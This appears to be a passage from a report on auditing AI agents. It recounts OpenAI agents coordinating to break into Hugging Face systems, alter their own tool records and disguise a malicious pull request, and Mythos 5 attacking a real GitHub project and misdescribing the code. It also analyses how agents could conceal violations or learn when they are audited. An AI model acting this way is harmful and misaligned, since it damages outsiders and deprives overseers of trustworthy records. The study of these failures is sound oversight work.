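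They didn't do so, because they expected a second check. Their instructions said that an agent would fail if it used anything but the specified weakness, and they concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if the computed flag had already appeared in its transcript, since they thought the grader would find it there. This belief explains why they wanted to change the record of their actions and why they looked for information about the grader on Hugging Face's servers.

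An auditor therefore needs both the reasoning and the grader's settings. An auditor with only the reasoning might report that OpenAI's grader examined transcripts, while one with only the settings might conclude that the agents couldn't have been trying to pass, because they were already able to pass.

The agents' actions are also evidence that they believed this. Experimenting with tool records could crash an agent's own run, and several agents seem to have ended their runs this way. They are unlikely to have taken that risk to fool a reader they didn't think existed. Their actions are therefore better evidence than their written statements alone, which might not have reflected what they believed.

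The evidence on the exact motive for the attack is weaker. The investigators had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% with understanding the grader and about 30% with solutions or other runs.

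Wijk and colleagues say that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the grader, not stealing answers. But they didn't have time to check the model's labels, and the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent could also read other runs to learn how the grader worked. If the model wrongly put 15 of the 100 agents in the first group instead of the second, correcting those labels would make the groups equal. It's safe to say that nearly all of these agents wanted information about the grader, but which motive was more common is less certain.

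The reasoning is better evidence that particular agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote that breaking into outside systems was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is hard to read as confusion. It is harder to say how often agents reasoned like this, because the search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

### Reviewers that adopted the agents' view

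Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits and received well over a thousand pages of results. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The reviewers made ordinary mistakes, some unnoticed for a while. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators were more worried that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

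The investigators' main example is a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had described it as temporary network diagnostics. The AI reviewer that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then gave the case to a second AI reviewer. It suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board and might have believed that the project's owner approved too.

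The board's approval came from other agents taking part in the same unauthorised activity, so it was no excuse. The second opinion made the first error worse, as one would expect if the reviewers' errors are correlated. The case also shows how a reviewer that reads an agent's reasoning can come to accept its excuses, as may have happened in AISI's later test.

In another transcript, an agent wrote that one option would be "less suspicious". The AI reviewer argued that the agent was thinking of an automatic filter, not a person, and this lenient reading may well be correct. The pull request was easier to judge because the investigators could compare its description with what the change did.

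This bias makes some findings less trustworthy than others. The AI reviewers reported that agents reasoned about hiding from humans only rarely and weakly. A reviewer that makes excuses for agents would tend to report this, so the finding needs independent confirmation. The reviewers also found only three to six cases in which an agent considered warning a human, and none in which an agent actually warned one. This is easier to believe because a sympathetic reviewer would have no obvious reason to overlook such cases.

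The investigators saw no clear sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also suspect that it made the agents' cooperation sound more impressive than it was. A model from another company could have reviewed a sample of the same transcripts to show which errors were specific to GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, using AI reviewers was the only practical way to cover this much material in the time available. The investigators acknowledge that they understand this incident less well than simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

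### How the findings changed over three visits

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days. Each time they returned, they had more material or more time, and they revised their report substantially.

| Visit (2026) | Material | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries; later about 200 more transcripts and the full board | No confident conclusions, because they didn't know how complete the material was |
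| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board | Kinds of messages and attitudes to ethical limits clearer; most attack activity missing from the transcripts; sophistication of the cooperation still uncertain |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts in total | Main projects and their order reconstructed; altered tool records discovered |

How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as how many it provided. It found the first 285 by searching for signs of steps in the break-in. These transcripts help explain how the attack worked, but they can't show what share of the agents on the board took part, because the search favoured agents that did. For the last visit, OpenAI provided every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that matched a simple search for the message board. The investigators could state this rule and test the result.

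A more complete set of records also corrected a misunderstanding. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, for a phase of some large project. It was actually part of an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. Someone who read only the board could have described a project phase that never existed and missed one of the main organisers.

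The investigators might never have received the larger set if they hadn't measured the coverage of the smaller one. On August 3, they sent OpenAI an optional request for broader data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because assembling more would take a long time. The investigators' second report then warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated the measurement, got a similar result and invited the investigators back to examine a much fuller set. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, its report would not have included the altered tool records.

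Some findings in the final report still rely on evidence from the earlier visits, including the search for agents that knew they were exceeding their task and several others that the investigators mark in footnotes. An auditor who cites one of these findings shouldn't assume that it has the same coverage as the final set.

### Scope, redactions and independence

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered, and it and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These included what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's own inquiry or its safeguards.

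OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so many passages appear only in paraphrase. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

Critics have argued that a report produced on these terms isn't independent, and that the arrangement let OpenAI take credit for outside scrutiny without fully submitting to it. OpenAI was the company under investigation, yet it chose the period, supplied the records and the reviewing model, could redact the text, and can refuse access next time. Some also objected that the team was far too small, or that the investigators should have withdrawn when they couldn't examine how the cooperation had started.

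Wijk and colleagues disclose most of these terms. METR accepted the computing credits but took no payment. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes a redaction. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for providing more data when asked.

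The redacted report still describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another firm and altering their own records, so the redactions don't seem to have turned it into a defence of the company. Without the report, the public would have had to rely on accounts from the companies involved. But readers have only the investigators' word that the missing material was unimportant, and the investigators had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

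The limited scope is probably the more serious problem. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. In that transcript, from June 26, an agent discovers that others are already using a message board to help each other. OpenAI has said that agents had used such boards in training since May. The behavior therefore began before the board of July 8, and the transcripts, which cover more than 90% of the activity in one week, contain almost nothing about how it developed. OpenAI also redacted some of the context about how it had trained and used the internal model, which an auditor would need to explain the behavior.

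## Combining sources that disagree: the probability reasoning

In this invented example, a company's agents have completed 100,000 runs, of which 2,000 (2%) violate its rules. Two reviewers check every run. One reads only the tool trace and flags 80% of the violating runs, but also 5% of the compliant ones. The other reads only the visible reasoning and flags 60% of the violating runs and 2% of the compliant ones. When the trace reviewer flags a run and the reasoning reviewer does not, the auditor wants to know how likely a violation is and whether to investigate.

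### How much one flag proves

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of violating runs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent runs it flags. The trace reviewer flags 1,600 of the 2,000 violating runs and 4,900 of the 98,000 innocent ones. So 1,600 of its 6,500 flags, or 24.6%, are correct. Most of the flags are false even though the reviewer is fairly good, because there are 49 innocent runs for every violating one.

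Odds make the same calculation easier to extend. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 80/5 = 16. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a violation before the flag by this ratio to get the odds after it. The odds start at 1 to 49 and become 16 to 49, which is a probability of 16/65, or 24.6%.

The trace reviewer's rates are realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had several models review agent transcripts that people at METR had labelled. With false positives held at 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. But most of the sandbagging was produced artificially, by telling a model to sabotage its task and then cutting the instruction out of its reasoning, so the rates for natural cases may differ.

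The 2% violation rate is also plausible for some agents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, automatic judges found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of public coding sessions. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the same post reports rates of 0.0% for this behaviour and 0.1% for severe overselling of results. If only 0.1% of runs contained violations, a run flagged by the trace reviewer would have a 1.6% chance of containing one, instead of 24.6%. To interpret a flag, an auditor therefore needs some idea of how common violations are among the agents she is auditing.

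Small differences in the false-positive rate greatly affect how strongly a flag indicates a violation. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that if one criterion were dropped from the rule for flagging a run, one version of the audit would catch 61.7% of unsafe runs with 7.4% false positives, and another would catch 63.0% with 4.4%. The sensitivities are almost the same, but the likelihood ratios are 8.3 and 14.3. If 2% of runs contained violations, the probability that a flagged run contained one would be about 15% with the first version and 23% with the second.

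### When the other reviewer finds nothing

A clean result also has a likelihood ratio. The reasoning reviewer finds nothing in 40% of violating runs and 98% of innocent ones, so the ratio is 40/98, or about 0.41. Multiplying the odds of 16 to 49 by 0.41 gives odds of about 2 to 15, which is a probability of 11.8%.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent given the truth. Among violating runs, the reasoning reviewer must be equally likely to catch those that the trace reviewer caught and those it missed. Among innocent runs, it must be equally likely to raise a false alarm whether or not the trace reviewer did. On that assumption, the 100,000 runs divide up like this:

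| Trace reviewer | Reasoning reviewer | Violating runs | Innocent runs | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 960 | 98 | 90.7% |
| Flag | Clean | 640 | 4,802 | 11.8% |
| Clean | Flag | 240 | 1,862 | 11.4% |
| Clean | Clean | 160 | 91,238 | 0.2% |

In this example, clean reasoning roughly halves the suspicion, but it would reduce it less if agents wrote innocent-looking reasoning. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports that monitoring can falter when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem. If the reasoning reviewer caught only 20% of violations, a run with a trace flag and clean reasoning would have a 21% chance of containing a violation, not far below the 24.6% for a trace flag alone.

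The sensitivity also depends on the agent. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of agents that cheated on coding tasks, Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict with its instructions in 84% of its cheating episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. If neither model ever reports a conflict that didn't exist, silence from Kimi K3 has a likelihood ratio of 0.16 and is quite reassuring, but silence from Gemini 3.6 Flash has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the auditor's opinion.

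### When the reviewers make the same mistakes

Now suppose that the reviewers' individual rates stay the same but their errors are correlated, so that both reviewers flag the same 55% of violating runs and the same 1.5% of innocent ones. That makes 1,100 violating and 1,470 innocent runs with two flags, and the probability that a run with two flags is a violation falls from 90.7% to 42.8%.

If their errors were independent, both sources would flag 80% × 60% = 48% of violating runs and 5% × 2% = 0.1% of innocent ones. Here they both flag 55% of violating runs, which is only slightly more, but 1.5% of innocent ones, which is fifteen times as many. The likelihood ratio for two flags is therefore 55/1.5, or about 37, not the 16 × 30 = 480 that multiplying the separate ratios would give.

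Once the trace reviewer has flagged a run, a flag from the reasoning reviewer is much weaker evidence than it would be alone. Among the runs the trace reviewer flagged, the reasoning reviewer also flags 1,100 of the 1,600 violating runs (69%) and 1,470 of the 4,900 innocent ones (30%). Its flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, compared with 30 alone. The two flags together give a 42.8% probability of a violation, less than five points above the 38.0% from the reasoning reviewer's flag alone.

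Nearly all of this damage comes from shared false alarms. If the reviewers agreed more often on violating runs but still had independent false alarms, the probability of a violation after two flags would be 91.8%, slightly higher than before. Shared mistakes on violating runs instead increase the number of violations that neither reviewer flags, from 160 to 300.

Both reviewers could easily share false alarms. For example, they might both flag any run in which an agent edits a test file, even when the user asked for the edit. Agents can also cause shared misses. *The Agent Knew* (2026) points out that the two usual forms of oversight, human approval of risky actions and monitoring of what the agent writes, both depend on the agent. It describes agents that took a forbidden action, then asked for permission as if they hadn't, and reported that they couldn't complete the task because permission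 was denied. The approval record and the report then agree, but both are misleading because the agent misrepresented what it had done.

### Why a majority vote loses information

A majority vote among three reviewers can give opposite verdicts on two runs that are about equally likely to be violations, because it counts every reviewer equally, even one that adds no evidence. Suppose the company adds a copy of the reasoning reviewer that always gives the same verdict as the original, and that the original's errors are independent of the trace reviewer's. The majority clears a run that only the trace reviewer flags, but finds a violation in a run that only the reasoning reviewer and its copy flag. The probability of a violation is 11.8% in the first case and 11.4% in the second.

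A vote also doesn't account for how rare violations are. In the correlated example, most of the runs that both reviewers flag are innocent. A vote doesn't account for how reliable each verdict is either, so a clean result from a reviewer that misses nearly every violation can cancel out a flag from one that rarely raises a false alarm.

It is also unclear how to count a model's refusal to assess a run. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the auditing model refused to assess 14 unsafe runs and one safe one. If the test had about as many safe runs as unsafe ones, a refusal had a likelihood ratio of around 14 in favor of the run being unsafe, almost as strong as the trace reviewer's flag. Treating refusals as missing data would discard that evidence. By contrast, when Hall and Thompson used their original prompt, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused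 to label any of the logs, so their refusals gave no information about any particular log.

### When to investigate

A run can be worth investigating even if it probably contains no violation. Suppose an investigation is a loss of 1 unit and a missed violation is a loss of 50. If the auditor doesn't investigate, her expected loss is 50 times the probability of a violation. This exceeds 1 when the probability is above 1/50, so any run with more than a 2% chance of a violation is worth investigating.

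A run with a trace flag and clean reasoning has an 11.8% probability of being a violation, well above the 2% threshold for investigating. Leaving it alone has an expected loss of 5.9 units, against 1 for investigating it. The clean reasoning is a good reason to investigate runs with two flags first, but not a reason to skip this one. For clean reasoning to bring the probability back down to 2%, it would need a likelihood ratio of 1/16, which would require the reasoning reviewer to catch about 94% of violations.

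This calculation assumes that an investigation always finds the violation and prevents the whole loss. If it succeeded only 80% of the time, the threshold would rise to 2.5%. Whether a flag justifies an investigation also depends on how common violations are. In the population where only 0.1% of runs contain violations, a trace flag raises the probability of a violation to only 1.6%, so one flag wouldn't justify an investigation.

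The company may also have too few people to investigate every run above the threshold, which, with independent errors, means all 8,602 runs with at least one flag. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) find that when regulators have little time to review an AI's flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as the ability to detect violations. They also find that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. If this company could investigate only 2,000 runs, a reviewer that caught a few more violations by raising thousands of extra flags could leave it worse off.

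### Estimating error rates without knowing the answers

So far we have assumed that the error rates are known. A real auditor could measure them in known-answer tests with planted behaviours, but planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones. She could also estimate them from the pattern of agreement between reviewers, without knowing which runs contain violations.

Dawid and Skene published a method for doing this in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They applied it to anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. Adapted to agent runs, it works as follows:

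1. Make a first guess at the probability of a violation in each run, for instance from the share of reviewers that flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate each reviewer's error rates from them.
3. Use the error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability for each run.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This can work only if the data contain enough information to determine the error rates. With two reviewers and one population of runs, the auditor has five unknowns: the share of runs with violations, and a sensitivity and a false-positive rate for each reviewer. The auditor can observe the shares of runs flagged by both reviewers, by only the trace reviewer, by only the reasoning reviewer, and by neither. These four shares must add up to 100%, so only three are independent, which is too few to determine five unknowns.

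In the invented example, with independent errors, the auditor would see 1,058 runs with two flags, 5,442 with only a trace flag, 2,102 with only a reasoning flag and 91,398 with none. She would see the same counts, apart from rounding, if 4% of runs contained violations, the trace reviewer had a sensitivity of 66.5% and a false-positive rate of 4%, and the reasoning reviewer had a sensitivity of 37.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Then a run with only a trace flag would have a 31% chance of containing a violation instead of 11.8%. More runs wouldn't help her choose between the two explanations.

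A third reviewer solves the counting problem, because there are then seven unknowns and the eight patterns of flags have seven independent frequencies. Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) gives another solution, which uses two tests in two populations with different rates of disease. Here, these would be two reviewers and two groups of runs. The six unknowns are each group's violation rate and the reviewers' four error rates, which are the same in both groups. Each group supplies three independent frequencies, for a total of six. If the violation rates were equal, the second group would only repeat the information from the first.

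Both solutions require independent errors given the truth. If errors can be correlated in any way, three reviewers leave 15 unknowns and still only seven frequencies. The method can also fail without any warning. Suppose the correlated reviewers from the example check two groups of runs, with violations in 2% and 10% of them, and the auditor applies Hui and Walter's method as if the errors were independent. With enough runs, she would get these estimates:

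| Quantity | True value | Estimate assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the two groups | 2% and 10% | 4.0% and 10.8% |
| Trace reviewer: sensitivity, false positives | 80%, 5% | 91.7%, 2.9% |
| Reasoning reviewer: sensitivity, false positives | 60%, 2% | 69.1%, 0.4% |
| Probability of a violation after two flags (2% group) | 42.8% | 99.6% |

The method treats the shared false alarms as successful detections, so it overestimates how accurate both reviewers are. Because there are as many unknowns as observed frequencies, the estimates also fit the frequencies exactly, and the auditor can't detect the error from the data. With a third group of runs, she would have nine frequencies and only seven unknowns, so a poor fit could reveal the problem. Thoroughly investigating even 100 of the runs that both reviewers flagged would be a more direct check. On average, she would find about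 43 violations, while the model predicts nearly 100.

The reviewers' error rates also have to be the same in every group. The public coding sessions and Transluce's own have usefully different rates of severe misbehaviour, but the reasoning reviewer's sensitivity would also differ between them if one group consisted mostly of agents that explain their cheating, as Kimi K3 does, and the other of agents that don't. Error rates can also change over time. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends tracking versions of the auditing agents and their prompts, and re-evaluating them periodically along with the system under audit.

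A company that only wants to know how common violations are needs less than this. The trace reviewer flags 6.5% of all runs. Subtracting its 5% false-positive rate leaves 1.5%, and dividing that by the difference between its sensitivity and its false-positive rate (75 percentage points) gives 2%, the true rate of violations. Hall and Thompson also conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating the average rate of bad behaviour, but don't seem good enough when it's important to catch nearly every case. The correction is still sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the auditor believed that rate was 6% when it was actually 5%, she would estimate that only about 0.7% of runs contained violations.

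### Separate construction and independent failure

An auditor might use reviewers built by different companies, hoping that their errors will be independent. Knight and Leveson tested a similar assumption in a 1986 experiment on software reliability. Some engineers had proposed having separate teams each write a version of a critical program, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, a majority would almost never be wrong at the same time.

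Knight and Leveson had programmers at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case much more often than independence would predict, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failure. Although the programmers worked separately, they were solving the same problem, and some inputs were harder to handle correctly than others.

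Inputs that are difficult for two programs are enough to correlate their errors. Suppose each program fails on 1% of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 case in 10,000. Now suppose that 2% of cases are difficult, and that each program fails independently on half of those and on no others. Each program still fails on 1% of all cases, but both fail on 50 in 10,000.

The experiment shows that building versions separately doesn't prove that their errors are independent. It involved one problem and human programmers, so it doesn't show how strongly the errors of AI reviewers are correlated. A vote among versions can still correct some failures. Models from different companies were probably trained on much of the same text, and they may share other weaknesses. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* cites earlier research that evaluators based on language models inherit limitations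 of the models they evaluate. An auditor therefore has to measure how often two reviewers fail together on runs where she already knows the correct answer.

### When auditing changes what agents do

These calculations treat sensitivity as fixed, but agents that expect an audit may hide violations better. Suppose concealment halves the trace reviewer's sensitivity to 40% while 2% of runs still contain violations. The reviewer then flags 5.7% of runs instead of 6.5%. An auditor who still assumed 80% sensitivity would estimate that 0.9% of runs contained violations, and would report that the rate had more than halved when it hadn't changed.

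Economists usually analyse audits as a deterrent. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives a simple version of this analysis. Someone who gains *G* from undetected cheating and loses *R* if caught has no reason to cheat when the chance of detection is at least *G*/(*G* + *R*). If that chance is 10%, the loss must be at least 9 times the gain, and if it's 5%, at least 19 times. Rare audits can therefore deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. But the penalty must be much larger if the cheater can secretly make several independent attempts and is caught only if all of them are detected. With five attempts and a 10% chance of detection in each, the chance of being caught is 0.001%, so the loss must be at least 99,999 times the gain.

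*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) adds concealment to this kind of model. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and, if it chooses the latter, how much to hide it. For example, it might rewrite a command history or take a step through a part of the system with poorer logging. The provider chooses the probability of each audit, the penalties and the objective on which it trains the agent.

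In the model, more auditing deters some agents but gives those that still break the rules more reason to hide it. The catch rate, which is the chance of detecting an agent that breaks the rules, can therefore fall as auditing increases. Suppose 100 agents break a rule and audits catch 40 of them. Under stricter auditing, 90 still break it, but they hide it better and audits catch only 18. Detections have fallen by 55%, while violations have fallen by 10%. The remaining violations can also do more harm to outsiders than before.

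Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can still deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance whether it will face an audit, and the provider can make the penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward. The evidence has to survive because the expected penalty is the audit probability times the chance that an audit finds the violation times the size of the penalty. If a violation brings a gain of 1, an audit finds it half the time, and the penalty is 100, auditing 2% of runs is enough. If easy concealment reduces the chance of finding it to 1%, deterrence would require auditing every run. If the agent can erase the evidence completely and still gain overall from the violation, no penalty or amount of auditing will deter every type of agent.

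Severe penalties similarly deter less when an agent can learn in advance whether it will be audited. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the agent, and it must give up 2 to find out whether a run will be audited. If audits are rare, it will usually learn that the run is safe, so checking is worthwhile. An agent that checks first never risks the penalty, because it commits the violation only when there is no audit. In this simplified case, the company would have to audit at least 80% of runs to stop this strategy from being worthwhile, however large the penalty. Gans and Holden show more generally that harsher penalties can't reduce the necessary audit rate below a certain minimum.

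Companies should therefore be careful about how they choose runs to audit. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) found that models told to choose customer requests at random for human review tended to follow rules based on the requests' identifiers. Someone who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could avoid review. Choosing the runs with an ordinary random number generator after the agent has finished would remove this weakness.

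Gans and Holden use their model to explain the Hugging Face attack. In their analysis, the condition that evidence survives held for the main violation. But the agents expected disqualification at worst, which would lose them no more than the credit for the task, and OpenAI had set the grader in advance, which made it worth learning about. Giving up on an impossible task earned nothing, so an unauthorised attempt that used up nothing the agents valued could never leave them worse off than stopping. Based on the model, one possible remedy is to give credit for stopping when a task has no authorised solution, which would reduce the gain from cheating without requiring better detection.

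These results depend on strong assumptions about the agent. It must understand the scoring rules, judge the chance of an audit correctly and choose whatever serves its objective best. The provider must also be able to write penalties that affect those choices, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its options. Their working paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and it derives its results from a theoretical model instead of measuring how agents respond to different audit rates.

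Some evidence suggests that real agents respond differently. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a threat of review deterred only one of the study's registered models, while one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. A purely calculating agent would respond to the threat and ignore a rule with no penalty. So a company shouldn't use a model that assumes purely calculating agents to decide how few audits it needs. The warning about catch rates needs much weaker assumptions, since it applies to any agent that hides more when it expects a check, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to do.

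## What the cases share and how to investigate a conflict

The audits described so far fall into six cases. In each of them, at least two sources supported different answers.

| Case | Sources in conflict | What decided the matter | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release o3 | The model's claims to have run code; the record of its tools | The model had no tool for running code | Why it made the claims |
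| GPT-5.6 Sol and the SWE-bench audits | Scores; transcripts and test code | Reviewers read the runs, and engineers compared the tests with the problem descriptions | GPT-5.6 Sol's real time horizon; faults in problems that nobody audited |
| Hints and AISI's reviewer | Visible reasoning; causes and actions known from elsewhere | Researchers changed only the hint, so they knew what had changed the answer | Why a reviewer missed more violations when it could read the reasoning |
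| Evaluation awareness in Claude models | Visible reasoning; internal readouts | Steering settled part of it | How much awareness changes behaviour, and what exactly the readouts track |
| Planted behaviours | Auditors' conclusions from transcripts, probes and further training; the planted behaviour | The researchers knew what they had planted | Whether the results carry over to natural behaviour |
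| The Hugging Face attack | Tool records; visible reasoning and the message board | Much fuller transcripts, in which agents described their own tampering | Any subtler tampering; how the behaviour began |

The investigators usually settled a conflict with information from outside both sources, and rarely by deciding which one to trust more. Transluce knew which tools it had given o3, and AISI's red team knew which models it had trained to underperform. The Hugging Face investigation is an exception, because the agents' own reasoning exposed the false tool records.

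### Why the sources disagreed

Some of these conflicts came from missing data. The first transcripts OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators left out most of the attack, and a larger set cleared up much of the confusion. More data of the same kind won't help if an instrument is faulty. A SWE-bench test that requires an undisclosed function name rejects a correct solution every time, so a hundred more runs would only make an auditor more confident of a wrong verdict. She has to repair the test or try it on solutions she already knows are correct.

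More data from the same log won't help with altered records either. An agent that could change one entry could probably change others, so the auditor needs a record the agent couldn't change.

Sometimes two sources disagree and both are accurate. o3 claimed to have run Python when it hadn't, and a Claude model may represent a grader internally without mentioning it in its text. In such cases the disagreement is what the auditor was looking for, and she would miss it if she dismissed one of the sources as an error. She therefore needs to find out what caused a conflict before she tries to resolve it.

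### Could one source settle everything?

The claim that no source is ground truth for every question rests on three premises:

1. Audits ask different kinds of question: what an agent did, why it did it, and what it would do in other conditions.
2. No single source can answer all of them.
3. Even where a source can answer a question, it may be incomplete, wrong or altered, and the auditor can't rule this out from that source alone.

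If these are true, an auditor needs different sources for different questions, and some outside reason to trust each one.

The first premise is true of audits in general, though a particular audit may need to answer only one question, such as whether the billing company's refunds work. The second premise would hold even with a perfect recording of every tool call, activation and change to the environment. Such a recording would be several sources stored together, and it wouldn't show what the agent would have done with other instructions, because that takes a new run.

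The third premise needs a qualification, since a valid signature does show that nobody has changed a log since it was signed. But a signed log can still leave things out or record the wrong thing. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, from the service that fingerprinted web addresses, 294 of the 298 pages whose fingerprint had changed between visits had the same length as before. A monitor that recorded only lengths would have missed nearly 99% of the changes, even if it had signed every reading correctly.

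The strongest objection is that many questions are factual, and a protected external log seems to be enough to answer them. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agent sent anything to the internet. All the agent's traffic has to pass through a separate machine, which logs every connection and can't be altered by the agent. If the log is empty, the agent sent nothing, and reading its reasoning or running a probe would be a waste of time.

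The objection is right about that question. A source can be ground truth for one question without being ground truth for all of them, and auditors should use this where they can. But the log can't show that all the traffic passes through the machine, or that the agent can't reach that machine, so the auditor has to check both by examining the network's configuration or testing it. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, reports that METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities both times. These results are a good reason to test any log that is supposed to be protected, though they don't show that network logs are weak, because the systems attacked do more than log traffic.

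### A network alert at the AI Security Institute

Few incidents raise only plain questions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one that began on July 28, 2026, when AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI was testing seven models on simulated company networks, in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

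The alert showed that something unusual was happening, but not what the agent was trying to do. Staff read the agent's activity and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then scanned all the transcripts automatically, had experts analyse them by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

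The inquiry began with the network log, and the transcripts showed how far the problem went. Public records on GitHub also mattered, but they contained false statements by the agent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when a user called the code malicious, the agent claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while it replaced the harmful part with a new version.

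The alert also came late. The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28, and AISI says monitoring built for the evaluation could have caught them sooner. Because the agents were allowed to use the internet, an agent that had reached GitHub without Tor might not have triggered an alert. AISI has since searched its older records, scanning around 40,000 past transcripts according to iTnews.

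None of this settled what the agent believed. At one point in its reasoning, it wrote that "it seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", but it still appears to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise.

AISI investigated this by giving Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either letting it continue or asking it whether going ahead would be harmful, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI also edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked about as often as before. It agreed that the attack would do harm but still carried it out. No network log could have revealed this conflict, because it was between what the model said when asked and what it did when nobody asked.

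*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack. But the 83% figure applies to one point in one transcript, so it isn't the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in hacking tests. The other models may also have behaved differently partly because they were continuing a transcript that another model wrote.

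### Which source to rely on most

People who work on monitoring trust different kinds of evidence. The main reason for preferring records that an agent can't tamper with is that the agent might be an adversary. In that case, Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, its transcripts, reasoning and actions are "untrusted input", and companies should protect the systems that record them as carefully as any other security-critical system. Network logs kept on a separate machine come closest to meeting this standard. But Rein accepts that current AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in the agents' reasoning.

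Others favour visible reasoning because of that evidence. OpenAI found it far more useful to monitors than outputs alone. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and "the reasoning text it uses to plan its actions", alongside ordinary network monitoring. AISI also warns that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

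Supporters of internal readouts worry about what a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one reason outsiders can't learn enough by testing a finished model, and links this to the need for white-box access (access to the model's internals). Apollo wants evaluators to have "employee-equivalent access". It would benefit from this because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the earlier comparison of readouts with text in Claude Mythos Preview supports its concern.

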